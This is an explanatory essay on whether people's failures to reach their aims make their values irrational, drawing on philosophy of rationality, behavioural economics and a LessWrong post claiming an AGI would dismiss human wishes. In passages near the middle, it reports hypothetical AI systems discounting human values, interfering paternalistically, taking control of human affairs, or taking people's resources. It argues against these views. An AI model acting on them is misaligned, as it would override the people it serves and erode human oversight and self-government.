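# Whether people who fail to get what they want have irrational values

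## Beliefs, means, ends and success

Philosophers, psychologists and economists do not always mean the same thing by "rationality", but most writers would call it irrational to believe something against the evidence, or to want something and fail to do what it takes to get it. Whether a person's ultimate aims can also be irrational is an old dispute. People often fall short of their own aims, which can seem to show that something is wrong with the aims. The same inference comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence, where some people worry that a very rational machine would see little reason to respect what humans want because they pursue it so badly.

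A woman buys a gym membership in January because she wants to get fit, but by March she seldom goes. To work out what she has failed at, and whether that failure is irrational, we have to consider her beliefs, decisions and aims separately.

### Two kinds of rationality

The most familiar division is between epistemic and instrumental rationality. In *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, defines epistemic rationality as "systematically improving the accuracy of your beliefs" and instrumental rationality as "systematically achieving your values". Yudkowsky compares a belief to a map. Someone whose eyes or brain put a bookcase on the map where the room has none will walk over for a book and be disappointed. Instrumental rationality means steering events towards outcomes one ranks higher, which Yudkowsky sometimes calls "winning".

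Academic writers draw nearly the same distinction between epistemic and instrumental rationality, but they tend to define both by how a person thinks and chooses rather than by the results. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), John Brunero and Niko Kolodny count someone as instrumentally rational insofar as she "adopts suitable means to her ends". In *How Can Science Help Us Make Better Choices?* (Big Questions Online), the psychologist Keith Stanovich describes epistemic rationality as holding beliefs that match the available evidence, and sums up the two kinds as "what is true" and "what to do".

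This small difference in wording matters here because an inheritance would help the gym member achieve her values without improving any of her decisions. Yudkowsky's "systematically" partly addresses this, since one stroke of luck isn't systematic, but it is cleaner to keep success out of the definitions. Epistemic rationality is then forming beliefs that fit the evidence, and instrumental rationality is choosing suitable means to one's ends, given one's beliefs.

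The mathematical standard for rational belief is probability theory. Yudkowsky gives the example of a person who rates "Bill plays jazz" as less likely than "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz". Every accountant who plays jazz is a jazz player, so the first statement must be at least as probable as the second, whatever Bill is like. The usual standard for rational choice is expected utility. For each option, the chooser multiplies how much she values each possible outcome by its probability, then adds up the results. The rational choice is the option with the largest total. The calculation works equally well whether she values fitness or sitting still.

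The Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003) that epistemic rationality is not simply instrumental rationality aimed at truth. On the view Kelly rejects, people want true beliefs, and following the evidence is the way to get them. Kelly objects that there are many truths nobody particularly wants to know. A Harvard seminar handout on the paper, *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), lists examples such as whether Bertrand Russell was right-handed and whether the American politician Hubert Humphrey was an only child. Kelly would even prefer not to know how an unseen film ends, but if a friend who has seen it blurts out the ending, Kelly has excellent reason to believe it.

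A defender of the instrumental view can reply that the wish for truth is still there in the film case and that the wish to enjoy the film outweighs it. That may be right, but it is hard to see what would outweigh the wish for truth in the case of Humphrey's siblings.

A belief can also be useful even when the evidence is against it. *The Instrumental Conception of Epistemic Rationality* (Bondy, 2012) discusses Alexei, who has good evidence that his wife is unfaithful. He also knows that unless he believes she is faithful, he will turn cold towards her and the marriage will end, which he desperately wants to avoid. Believing in her fidelity would best serve his ends, but it goes against his evidence. The belief therefore seems epistemically irrational but practically sensible, a description that requires two notions of rationality.

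### The question the pair leaves out

We can ask whether a person's beliefs fit the evidence and whether her choices suit her aims, but neither question covers whether the aims themselves are rational, or whether aims can be rational at all.

Stanovich calls a theory of rationality narrow if it takes a person's desires as given, and broad if it evaluates them too. A narrow theory is more precise because the mathematics of choice applies to it directly, but Stanovich points out that under it Hitler might come out as rational, so long as he obeyed the axioms of choice while pursuing his "grotesque desires". The political theorist Jon Elster drew a similar distinction. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, describes Elster's thin theory as the economist's usual apparatus of preferences and feasible options, and his broad theory as a more demanding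 one that also asks whether the beliefs and preferences are rational. Philosophers have disagreed about whether a person's ultimate aims can be irrational since at least the eighteenth century, when David Hume denied that an aim could be contrary to reason unless it rested on a false belief.

The word "aim" is too loose to settle this question. An end (or aim) is whatever a person wants to bring about, and most ends are instrumental, meaning that the person wants them for the sake of something else. The gym member wants to catch the 6.15 bus so that she can reach the gym, reach the gym so that she can exercise, and exercise so that she can get fit. Fitness is a final end if she wants it for its own sake, but another means if she wants it only to keep up with her grandchildren.

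Means can contribute to ends in several ways, as Brunero and Kolodny explain. Flicking a switch causes a room to light up. Playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata. Registering for a conference is a precondition of attending it, and getting vaccinated prevents an illness that would have kept someone from finishing the school year. Buying a gym membership is also a precondition, since it gives the woman access to the gym but doesn't itself make her fit. She has taken a necessary step towards her end, but not the steps that would cause it.

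A person's values are her final ends and the weight she gives to each. A preference ranks one option above another, and it may reflect her values, her beliefs, or both. Suppose she prefers the gym to running in the park. She might enjoy the gym more, or she might believe that running ruins the knees. In the second case, a doctor who talked her out of that belief would reverse her preference without changing her values. A strange preference is therefore weak evidence of a strange value until we know what the person believes.

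### Coherence and good reasons

The question of what it would be rational for someone to do is also ambiguous. Brunero and Kolodny distinguish two things it can mean. It can ask which action or intention would cohere with the person's other beliefs, intentions and preferences, or it can ask what the person actually has reason to do. The answers often agree, but two of Brunero and Kolodny's cases show how they can differ.

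In one example, a woman wants a gin and tonic more than anything else at that moment. She believes the bottle in front of her contains gin, but it contains petrol. Her intention to mix it with tonic and drink it fits both her desire and her belief. Still, it is natural to say that she has no reason to drink it, since she wants gin.

In the other case, a madman wants above all to set off a nuclear war, and he knows that pressing a button will do it. He has no false beliefs, and his intention to press the button coheres with everything else in his mind. The question is whether he ought to press it.

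The answer depends on where reasons come from. According to a desire-based theory, what a person has reason to do depends on what that person wants, so the madman ought to press the button. According to a value-based theory, some ends are worth pursuing and others are not, whatever anyone wants, so he presumably ought not to press it. The drinker is less of a test because both theories can agree about her. A desire-based theorist can say that her reasons depend on what would really satisfy her desire, and petrol would not. (A desire-based theorist who makes reasons depend on the drinker's beliefs about her circumstances has to say instead that she ought to drink.) The drinker can therefore be corrected just by telling her what is in the bottle, but anyone who wants to tell the madman that he has no reason to press the button has to criticise his end.

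Coherence is easier to assess than reasons, so it tells an observer less. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), Benjamin Kiesewetter and Alex Worsnip give the example of someone who intends to shop for groceries today, believes that to do so she must get on her bike now, and does not intend to get on her bike. At least one of these has to change, and an observer can see that without knowing whether she needs groceries. Kiesewetter and Worsnip add that people who disagree about whether an end is worth pursuing can still agree that it is irrational to intend the end without intending the means one believes necessary.

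If a woman intends to get fit, believes that she must start going to the gym this week to do so, and does not intend to go this week, her attitudes clash. A personal trainer and a friend who thinks exercise is a waste of a short life will both see the clash. Their agreement about it doesn't support either one's view on whether fitness is worth wanting. The fault lies in the combination of attitudes, and the clash doesn't show that her end is the defective part.

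Philosophers disagree about whether "rational" should cover both coherence and responding to good reasons. Some, including John Broome, use it only for coherence and treat what a person ought to do as a separate question. Others also count a failure to respond to good reasons as irrational. Kiesewetter and Worsnip note that it is debatable how far this is a dispute about words. Either way, someone who calls a person irrational should say which failing they mean, because a person's ends can be excellent or terrible whether or not the person is coherent.

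### Good decisions and good outcomes

None of these definitions guarantees success. Kiesewetter and Worsnip discuss a well-known case of Broome's in which Lois doesn't know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but Lois can't be irrational for failing to respond to a fact she doesn't know. If she eats it and falls ill, her reasoning was no worse than that of another diner who ate the same kind of fish without salmonella.

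The gym member could be in a similar position. Suppose membership costs $70 a month and a single visit costs $10. She thinks there is a three in four chance that she will go twelve times a month, and a one in four chance that her employer will move her to an office in another town and she will manage only two visits. Paying by the visit would cost her $120 in the first case and $20 in the second, so the expected cost is 0.75 × $120 + 0.25 × $20, or $95. The $70 membership is therefore the better choice. If her employer then moves her and she pays $70 for two visits, she has still made a good decision, even though it turned out badly. The reverse can also happen, as when someone unwisely stakes their life savings on a horse and wins.

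People readily accept this distinction but find it hard to apply. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described to participants medical decisions and monetary gambles that other people had made under uncertainty, along with the outcomes. The participants understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, yet they rated the same decisions more favourably after a success than after a failure. The first of these experiments had only 20 participants, but Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 in a preregistered study, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, and found the bias again. So people who judge someone's rationality by their failures tend to judge too harshly.

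"Mistake" is a narrower term than "failure". A mistake is a choice that serves the chooser's own ends worse than another available option would have, because of a false belief or a failure to follow through. The woman who drinks petrol makes a mistake, and so does Lois, though Lois at least is not irrational. The gym member whose employer moves her makes no mistake, because she knew the odds and was unlucky. Calling a choice a mistake therefore already takes the chooser's own ends as the standard for judging it.

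Luck is a poor explanation when thousands of people fall short in the same way. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) studied the contracts and daily attendance of 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 per expected visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit, and they gave up average savings of $600 over the whole membership. The monthly contract saves money only above about seven visits a month. DellaVigna and Malmendier found this behaviour hard to reconcile with standard economic assumptions about beliefs and preferences.

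An average does not explain any one member's case, however, and there are at least five possible explanations for the woman who joined in January. She may have had bad luck, or held a false belief about the gym or herself. She may be weak-willed, or have another aim that competes with fitness for her evenings. Or she may never really have wanted to be fit.

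## The argument that AI will see humans as irrational

An observer who watches her skip the gym week after week may find it quicker to call her irrational than to ask which of these explanations is right. Since so many people do much the same, the observer may call people in general irrational too. Some writers expect a very intelligent machine to reach the same conclusion and to take human wishes less seriously as a result.

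One of them, who uses the name HumaneAutomation, published *AGI will know* on 20 March 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI that Yudkowsky founded. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can.) The post received ten comments and a score of zero, so it isn't a standard text, but others make the same inference, and the commenters found most of its weak points.

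HumaneAutomation holds that nearly everything people find important became important to them for emotional, non-rational reasons. An AGI would discover at once that people "quite literally can't be reasoned with" and would have to conclude that they are inferior. It would have read every psychology book and would know why people are like this, but that would only make them explainable. The author gives seven examples:

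- People give far more weight to what they have seen with their own eyes than to what they have heard or read.
- They judge their own worth by comparing themselves, often self-servingly, with whatever social groups happen to be around them.
- They like, want and crave things, which HumaneAutomation thinks can never be rational or objective. Many of these things they don't need, and some harm them in the long run.
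- Their mood affects how reliable they are, how well they reason and whether they act at all.
- They often decide first and find reasons afterwards.
- They are terrible at using probability in their decisions. After a plane crash, for instance, they ought to be more willing to fly, because crashes "almost never happen in quick succession".
- They value memories for their emotional intensity or personal associations. Nobody cares about a street because it has 25 lanterns or is 455 metres long, but a man may love it all his life because he met his wife there.

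HumaneAutomation then asks whether anyone would really want an AGI to share such beings' objectives, and suspects that wanting this means wanting an AGI that isn't rational either.

### The argument in steps

HumaneAutomation doesn't set out premises, and talks about inferiority more than about how much human values should count. The following is therefore a reconstruction:

1. People systematically fail to get what they want.
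2. Whoever systematically fails to get what they want is irrational.
3. Irrational beings have irrational values.
4. A fully rational agent gives irrational values no weight.
5. So a fully rational AI will give human values no weight.

Premise 2 needs some qualification, but we can grant it for the sake of argument. In that premise, "irrational" is a criticism of how people form beliefs and choose means. A woman who wants to get fit, knows that she has to exercise and never does may well deserve that criticism. In premise 3, the word has become a criticism of her values, including her desire to be fit. Her failure to exercise has no obvious bearing on whether that desire is irrational.

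We could try to repair the argument by using "irrational" only to mean bad at forming beliefs or choosing means. Premise 2 is then plausible. But final ends are neither beliefs nor choices of means, so "irrational values" can only mean something like "the values of someone who chooses badly", and premise 3 becomes true by definition. Premise 4 then becomes the claim that a fully rational agent gives no weight to the values of anyone who chooses badly, and HumaneAutomation offers no reason to believe this. A doctor whose patient keeps forgetting to take his tablets doesn't conclude that the patient's health is unimportant.

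If "irrational" instead means having ends that are not worth pursuing, premise 4 has some appeal, at least to someone who holds a value-based theory, and premise 3 is again true by definition. But premise 2 becomes the claim that people who keep failing to get what they want must want things not worth having. A student who fails her nursing exams every year is a counterexample, because becoming a nurse is worth pursuing.

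A defender of the argument could accept that the word changes meaning and treat premise 3 as a factual claim that beings who are bad at choosing means also tend to have bad ends. That might be true, but supporting it would take evidence about people's ends, and premise 1 is only about how well people achieve them.

"Fully rational" in premise 4 is ambiguous too. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The Most Important Question* (2019) contrasts the instrumental rationality of AI systems with rationality "without qualifications", the kind that a Kantian or a believer in objective moral facts has in mind. An instrumentally rational AI with the objective of helping people would give their values weight even if their thinking was muddled, whereas an AI with an unrelated objective would give those values no weight for their own sake, even if people reasoned flawlessly.

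An AI that was rational without qualification would respond to good reasons of every kind, and those reasons might favour people. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) examines a similar argument by Müller and Cannon, that a superintelligence would far exceed humans at ethical reasoning, so it would see how wrong it was to kill everyone to make paperclips and would change its goal. This is disputed, but the argument at least shows that a more rational AI need not be more dismissive of people. Real machines may not be fully rational in either sense. A contributor to *Humans are stunningly rational and stunningly irrational* expects every AI to have limited computing resources, and therefore its own shortcuts and biases.

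HumaneAutomation was probably right that AI would notice human irrationality. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 language models play a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If all the players reason perfectly and know that the others do, they all pick 0. Twenty-one of the models guessed differently depending on their opponents, with a median of 20 against humans and 0 against other AIs.

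A guess of 20 makes sense for a player who expects an average of 30, and Kim notes that people in earlier experiments most often guessed between about 22 and 33. So these models had a fairly accurate picture of how people reason, and they used it to try to win. Since every player in the game has the same aim, the guesses don't show what the models believe about human aims.

### Two other versions

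In a discussion titled *Why will an AGI be rational?*, one contributor reaches a similar conclusion by redefining rationality. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, so the contributor sometimes thinks of an agent as more rational the simpler the function that justifies its actions. Extreme rationality might then oppose human values, which are complex. The contributor admits to being confused about the subject. Under this definition, a man who wanted only to collect bottle tops would count as more rational than a man who wanted friends, interesting work and a family. It's hard to see why anyone who didn't already prefer simple aims would accept that.

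The other version appears in *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether AI models follow written specifications for their behaviour. The paper reproduces a sample exchange in which a user asks whether it would really be bad for superintelligent AI to take control of human affairs. The answer marked "bad", meaning one an AI should not give, calls attachment to human control "merely irrational status quo bias". Status quo bias is the tendency to favour an arrangement just because it already exists, and some resistance to AI rule may well come from it. But a person can also value human self-government for its own sake. She could agree that the AI would make better decisions and still object, without being mistaken about the consequences.

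### Sorting the seven examples

A commenter on *AGI will know* pointed out that the list mixes two things. Five of the examples are ways of being bad at getting what one wants: trusting one's own eyes too much, making self-serving comparisons, acting on moods, inventing reasons afterwards and misusing probability. The other two, people's likes and their treasured memories, are about wanting things that are complicated and hard to describe mathematically, known as the complexity of value. The commenter thought that only the first five should be called "irrationality", and said of the rest, "I want what I want".

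The mixture helps explain why premise 3 is easy to miss. If loving a street already counts as irrational in the same way as misjudging a probability, then irrational values are just another item on the list, and no further argument seems to be needed.

The street is a good test of the commenter's sorting. Suppose the man takes a longer route home to pass the place where he met his wife. He has no false belief about the street, and the detour is a sensible way to be reminded of that evening, if that is what he wants. Another street with just as many lanterns wouldn't serve that purpose. But suppose he buys a flat there because he expects the memory to cheer him every morning, and within a month he has stopped noticing it. His attachment has led him to a false belief about how he would feel, so the purchase may be a mistake, though the attachment itself is not.

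Likes and wants are harder to classify, because HumaneAutomation adds that some of them harm us. The commenter's defence covers a smoker who would rather smoke than live to ninety, but a smoker who wants above all to live to ninety is failing by his own standards.

*You are not too irrational to know your preferences*, by the LessWrong writer DaystarEld, argues that anyone who calls a person irrational must first show that they understand the person's goals, and then that they know something the person doesn't about why the action will fail. The first requirement distinguishes the two smokers. The second seems too strict, since the man who wants to reach ninety may know everything his doctor knows about cigarettes and still fail to quit.

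Some of the five supposed failures can also be harmless. A woman who travels to see an eclipse when she could have read about it may want to have seen it herself, and not be misjudging any evidence. A tenant who picks a flat on a hunch and later says she chose it for the low rent may be wrong about her reasons and still have the flat that suits her best. The commenter's sorting is a reasonable first guess, but an observer can't classify a particular case without finding out what the person wants and believes.

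HumaneAutomation's own advice to fly more willingly after a crash is mistaken. The stated reason looks like the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an independent event becomes less likely because it has just happened. StatsChat's *Air flight crash risk* (2014) uses a figure of 91 crashes in 3,650 days. If crashes happen independently, the expected number in any week is 91 × 7 ÷ 3,650, or about 0.17, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.17), or about 16%. That chance is the same after a crash as after a month without one.

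So about one crash in six happens within seven days of another, which is not "almost never". StatsChat also reports a calculation by the Cambridge statistician David Spiegelhalter that the worst eight-day period in ten years would most likely contain three crashes.

If crashes are not independent, the adjustment should probably go the other way. A contributor to a discussion called *Plane crashes* argues that a single accident should hardly affect anyone's travel plans, but that two or more close together should make a traveller hesitate, because they count against the assumption that crashes are independent. Someone who cancels a holiday over one crash is probably overreacting, so HumaneAutomation is right that people handle such cases badly. After a single crash, the better advice is to fly as willingly as before. Either way, there is nothing wrong with the nervous traveller's aim of arriving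 alive.

### Calculators, boats and small children

Another commenter on *AGI will know* saw no contradiction in a perfectly rational agent serving irrational people. A calculator doesn't refuse to do arithmetic because the person pressing the keys has an irrational scheme in mind. (Whether anyone can build a powerful AGI that serves people is, the commenter allowed, another matter.)

HumaneAutomation replied that an AGI could also work out how well a plan ought to go if everyone followed the best strategy, and would find people stubborn and uncooperative by comparison. If it designed a very efficient but ugly boat, it probably wouldn't mind making the boat prettier, even if it then performed worse. But if it tried to resolve the conflict over Kashmir and found people squabbling about details and honour while the suffering continued, it might decide that they weren't very interested in a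 solution and give their wishes less authority.

HumaneAutomation concedes most of the commenter's point with the boat example. The AGI simply adds a taste for pretty boats to the design brief, though HumaneAutomation had called exactly that kind of want irrational. Kashmir is a harder problem, but largely because people there want incompatible things. Some of them may value honour for its own sake, and it isn't obvious why that should count for less than wanting a handsome boat.

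The commenter with the calculator also objected to the word "inferior". An AI could make many factual judgements about people, such as whether they can keep a bargain, but the commenter couldn't see what calling people inferior would add. Someone replying further down the thread agreed that an AI would find people inconsistent and find it more effective to work without them, but saw no reason for it to feel frustration, which humans feel because of how they evolved.

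HumaneAutomation answered that humans are the only self-aware beings we know of, so we can't tell whether such feelings are unique to us or come with self-awareness. HumaneAutomation added that an agent that sees itself as an "I" would in any case compare itself with others and judge them better or worse by some measure. The author granted that the part about feelings was speculative.

Even if the comparison is inevitable, it doesn't determine how the AI would treat those who came out worse. HumaneAutomation suggests that the AI would see people much as we see small children, and doubts that it would make a good parent. But a parent who stops a child from running into the road overrules the child's judgement for the child's own sake. If the analogy holds, we should worry that the AI would interfere too much, which is a different fear from the one in the numbered argument.

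The commenter who sorted the examples thought people were in danger anyway. A superintelligence would be good at getting what it wants, and its goals need not be related to ours (the orthogonality thesis), so it might take the resources that people are using. Human incompetence would make this easier. On this account, the superintelligence would disregard human values because it doesn't share them, and would do so even if those values were perfectly rational.

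### Failure as evidence of what people value

The Kashmir case contains a better argument than the one about inferiority. An AI that watches people repeatedly wreck peace settlements might infer that they don't want peace very much, without judging them irrational. Premise 3 could be replaced with a weaker claim, that if a person keeps failing at an aim when the means are known and within reach, this is evidence that she doesn't value the aim very much.

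Repeated failure can be strong evidence that the gym member doesn't really want to get fit. Suppose we start out 80% confident that she does, which is odds of 4 to 1, and that a member who wants to get fit misses any given week with probability 0.6, while one who doesn't want to misses it with probability 0.9. One missed week lowers the odds to 4 × 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 2.7 to 1. If the weeks are independent, eight missed weeks in a row lower them to 4 × (0.6 ÷ 0.9)⁸, or about 0.16 to 1, which is a probability of about one in seven.

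The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.6. If she wants to get fit but her resolve collapses every evening, she too might miss nine weeks in ten, and the eight missed weeks wouldn't change the odds. Someone has to decide how a person who wants to be fit would behave, and her attendance record isn't enough to determine that. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* makes the general point by attributing several quite different aims to the same agent.

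Even good evidence gives the original argument little support. If she skips the gym because she would rather spend her evenings at home, she is getting what she wants, so premise 1 is false of her. An AI that worked this out would have a reason to discount what she says about fitness, but no reason to dismiss her wish to stay in.

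## When failing to get what one wants is irrational

Whatever the truth about the gym member, the argument from human failure also needs its second premise, that anyone who systematically fails to get what they want is irrational. So far we have only assumed this. The premise has some support, because almost everyone counts one way of failing as irrational. But that kind of failure is narrower than it sounds, and it doesn't include much of what goes wrong in people's lives.

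### What instrumental incoherence is

Philosophers call this failing instrumental incoherence. The shopper in the earlier example, who doesn't intend to get on her bike, is incoherent in this way. According to Brunero and Kolodny, a person is instrumentally incoherent when, at a single moment, she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. If her belief about the means is true, she won't achieve the end.

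The wording is precise because looser versions would count rational people as irrational. Someone who wants a BMW but doesn't intend to work at a job that would pay for one is not incoherent, since wanting something is less than intending it. Many people similarly want to be fit without intending to become fit. The person must also believe that the means is necessary. A traveller who intends to go to Alaska can refuse to fly if he plans to go by sea, and a gym member who intends to get fit can skip the gym if she plans to run in the park. And a dentist who intends to pull a tooth, knowing that it will hurt, need not intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether or not she intends it to hurt.

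The word "now" exempts the most people from the charge of irrationality. A student starting a doctorate knows that she will eventually have to submit some final paperwork, but she needn't intend to do so today if she trusts herself to intend it when the time comes. Brunero and Kolodny mention Joseph Raz's observation that opportunities for incoherence may therefore be very rare.

Getting fit leaves even more room than a doctorate. Sergio Tenenbaum, in *Rational Powers in Action III*, calls baking a cake a "gappy" action, because not everything the baker does while baking it is a means to the cake. Getting fit takes months and consists mostly of gaps. A woman who stays at home on Tuesday can still intend to get fit, provided she believes that Wednesday will do. If she believes the same thing about the next day every evening, she will never get fit, even though she is never incoherent. Her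 mistake is then a false belief about what she will do tomorrow, which is probably also unreasonable given how the earlier evenings went.

### Failure without irrationality, and the reverse

However, a false belief about the means can be reasonable. Brunero and Kolodny's example is a driver who intends to get to Memphis, believes that he must stay on the 95N to get there, and stays on it. The road doesn't go to Memphis, so he will be late. But his intentions fit his belief, so he isn't incoherent, and if he had good evidence for the belief, such as a map that had always been accurate, he isn't epistemically irrational either.

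The premise is about people who fail systematically, and taking one wrong road is not a systematic failure. But a reasonable false belief can last a long time and cause repeated failures. For centuries, patients who wanted to recover let physicians bleed them, on the best advice available. They repeatedly failed to get what they wanted, and most of them were probably no less rational than patients today.

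People can also seem to fail when they change their minds for good reasons. Suppose the gym member learns that getting fit would take four evenings a week and that she would have to leave her choir. She decides it isn't worth it and drops the plan. Anyone who looked only at her January resolution and her gym attendance would think she had failed. But she no longer intends to get fit, so she isn't neglecting that goal when she spends her evenings at choir practice.

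A clear case of irrationality would be something like John Broome's hotel fire, which Brunero and Kolodny also discuss. A man intends to live, and he knows that the hotel is burning and that he can escape only if he intends to go out through the open window. Yet he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the fire kills him. He has no false belief, which makes the case awkward for Hume, who thought that only the beliefs behind an action could be unreasonable. Rage, grief, depression or distraction can put people in a similar state in less dramatic ways.

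The singer would have been just as irrational if a firefighter had happened to carry him down a ladder and he had got exactly what he wanted.

### What the incoherent person has to change

Suppose the gym member really is incoherent one Tuesday. She intends to get fit, believes that she will do so only if she intends to go tonight, and doesn't intend to go. Philosophers disagree about what rationality requires of her, and the disagreement turns on where the word "requires" belongs:

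- Narrow scope: if she has the end and the belief, then rationality requires that she intend the means.
- Wide scope: rationality requires that, if she has the end and the belief, she intend the means.

On the narrow reading, she can comply only by intending to go. The wide reading requires her only to avoid the combination, which she can also do by giving up on fitness or by ceasing to believe that she has to go tonight. An observer who accepts the narrow reading will blame the missing intention. One who accepts the wide reading and knows only that she is incoherent can't tell whether the missing intention, the goal or the belief is at fault. Her incoherence gives neither observer a reason to blame her goal.

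The main objection to the narrow reading is that it seems to let people create reasons out of nothing. Brunero and Kolodny imagine someone who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow reading, rationality requires him to intend the murder. If people ought to do what rationality requires, then he ought to intend it, simply because he is ambitious. A defender can deny that people always ought to do what rationality requires. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report that Kolodny himself takes such cases to count against the authority of rational requirements, not against the narrow reading. But then calling someone irrational no longer implies that he had any reason to act differently.

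The wide reading seems to avoid the problem because the ruler can give up his ambition. But suppose he is psychologically unable to give up either the ambition or the belief. Then he can comply only by intending the murder. If he ought to comply, and ought to do whatever is necessary for that, then he ought to intend the murder after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* gives a reply by Michael Bratman, who thinks we have reason to be coherent only because we have reason to govern ourselves. A man who can't change his ends can't govern himself in that respect, so he has no reason to be coherent there. Brunero objects that a man who doesn't know he can't change his ends, and who deliberates carefully before choosing his means, does seem to be governing himself.

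Critics of the wide reading also complain that it treats the three ways of resolving the incoherence as equally acceptable. If the gym member stops believing that she needs exercise because she would rather not exercise, she has become coherent by wishful thinking. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe the usual answer: a separate rule forbids basing a belief on such a preference, so the wide-scope requirement doesn't have to.

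This answer deals with the belief, but giving up the end can look just as suspicious. The gym member might abandon her goal of fitness at six every evening, when she sees the sofa, and take it up again at ten, when the gym has closed. She is never incoherent at any single moment, so to explain what has gone wrong we need a requirement that applies over time, such as one against dropping intentions arbitrarily. Kiesewetter and Worsnip note that this sort of requirement is fairly widely accepted. But she may have an excellent reason to drop the plan, such as having just worked a double shift, so her attendance record alone can't show that she dropped it arbitrarily.

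### Whether anyone is ever incoherent

Some philosophers think nobody is ever irrational in the way I've said the gym member was that Tuesday, because a person who knowingly skips a necessary means to an end doesn't really intend that end.

Kant wrote that whoever wills the end also wills the indispensable means, so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions. Without that qualification, willing an end without willing the indispensable means would be impossible by definition. Finlay (2009) argues in *Against All Reason?* that a genuine requirement to take the means must be one that people can violate and that we can reasonably expect them to comply with. Finlay finds versions that meet one condition or the other, but none that meets both.

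Lee (2020), in *The Real Myth of Coherence*, supports a similar view with an imaginary conversation. A man says that he intends to visit a friend at three o'clock and that the only way to get there is to take a cab now. He isn't taking one, because he hates spending money on cabs. When asked whether he has given up on the visit, he says that of course he still intends to go. It is hard to hear this as anything but a joke, but it wouldn't be odd if he had said that he wanted or hoped to visit. Lee concludes that intentions and beliefs can't be incoherent while a person is actively using all of them.

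A person's attitudes can be incoherent when some of them are dormant, but Lee thinks this is often blameless. Someone decides at midnight to make an omelet for breakfast, knowing omelets require eggs. In the morning she finds that she is about to miss a conference deadline, works on her paper until noon and never thinks about breakfast. Few people would call her irrational, even though in a sense she still intends to make the omelet and hasn't formed an intention to break any eggs.

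On this account, either the man in the hotel has stopped intending to live or he isn't putting his intention and his belief together. If the account is right, the premise loses its clearest example. Lee still allows that people can be irrational, since they can respond badly to their reasons.

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Christine Korsgaard argues that to will an end is to commit oneself to taking the means. A person wills an end by having this commitment, even if she doesn't keep it. A gym member can therefore will her fitness and still fail to go, in which case she falls short of a standard she set for herself. Brunero and Kolodny object that some people pursue ends in which they see nothing good at all. It is doubtful that these people have prescribed those ends to themselves, but they can still choose means well or badly.

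Korsgaard adds that a person who always lets timidity, idleness or depression derail her never really wills anything. That may be true, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with failing once.

Each side of the dispute undermines a different step in the argument about AI. If Finlay and Lee are right, a woman who knowingly doesn't take a necessary means to an end has stopped intending that end, so she isn't failing at something she intends. If Korsgaard is right, she is irrational, but only by the standard of an end she is still committed to.

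### Weakness of will

Weakness of will, or akrasia, is acting against one's own judgement about what one ought to do. A woman on a sofa who says "I know I should go, and I'm not going" is an example. She judges that she should go, but she may have no intention of going. She sounds like most of us, whereas the man who won't pay for a cab sounds absurd.

In *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet* (2005), David Sobel discusses Raz's point that weakness of will can stop people from adopting ends they believe they should adopt, as well as from taking the means to their ends. A man may think he ought to make his health a priority and never do so. Raz concludes that there is no special kind of irrationality about means and ends. Sobel prefers to widen the category to cover every failure to follow one's own advice. He calls these "executive" failures and contrasts them with "investigative" ones,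 in which a person gets wrong what is worth having. The woman on the sofa has an executive problem, and we can't judge from it how well she investigated what is worth having.

Economists have a simple model of how a person can sincerely plan one thing and then do another. Suppose an hour at the gym costs the woman 6 units of effort on the day and brings her 8 units of health later. Like many people, she gives extra weight to whatever is happening now, and we can represent this by halving every payoff that lies in the future. On Monday, when she thinks about going on Tuesday, both the effort and the health lie in the future:

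½ × (−6) + ½ × 8 = +1

She plans to go. On Tuesday the effort is immediate, so she no longer halves it:

−6 + ½ × 8 = −2

She stays at home. She has learned nothing new about exercise, and she was right about the drawbacks and benefits on both days. This pattern, called present bias, can repeat indefinitely, because on Tuesday evening a visit on Wednesday is worth +1 again.

Tuesday's ranking may be as much her own as Monday's, rather than an interference with it. Monday's ranking does treat effort and health alike, and she would have given the same answer on Sunday or the Friday before. But she didn't have to get off the sofa on those days. It is easy to accept effort on behalf of one's future self, and on Tuesday she may have a better idea of how tired she is.

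A plan shouldn't always take priority over the choice a person later makes. Suppose a man resolves every Friday to spend Saturday answering email, and every Saturday he takes his daughter swimming instead. The calculation could be identical to the gym member's, with the pleasure of swimming as the immediate payoff, yet many people would say that on Saturday he does what he really cares about. The model describes the reversal but doesn't determine which ranking should count. We have to take the gym member's Monday ranking as the standard to call her skipped visit a mistake, and we need to know more about her to justify that choice.

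Her two rankings differ less than they seem to, however, because both sums include the 8 units of health. She still wants to be fit on Tuesday, and the rankings differ in how much immediate discomfort she thinks that is worth.

### What the gym members got wrong

DellaVigna and Malmendier's gym data may be a real-world example of this. Of the members who paid the full monthly fee, 80% would have saved money over their first six months by paying for each visit. They also seem to have expected to go more often. When DellaVigna and Malmendier asked 48 health club users in a shopping mall how often they would go the next month, the average answer was 9.5 visits, while members in the main data averaged 4.17. The comparison is only suggestive because these were different people, but someone who did go 9.5 times a month would be right to pay the flat fee.

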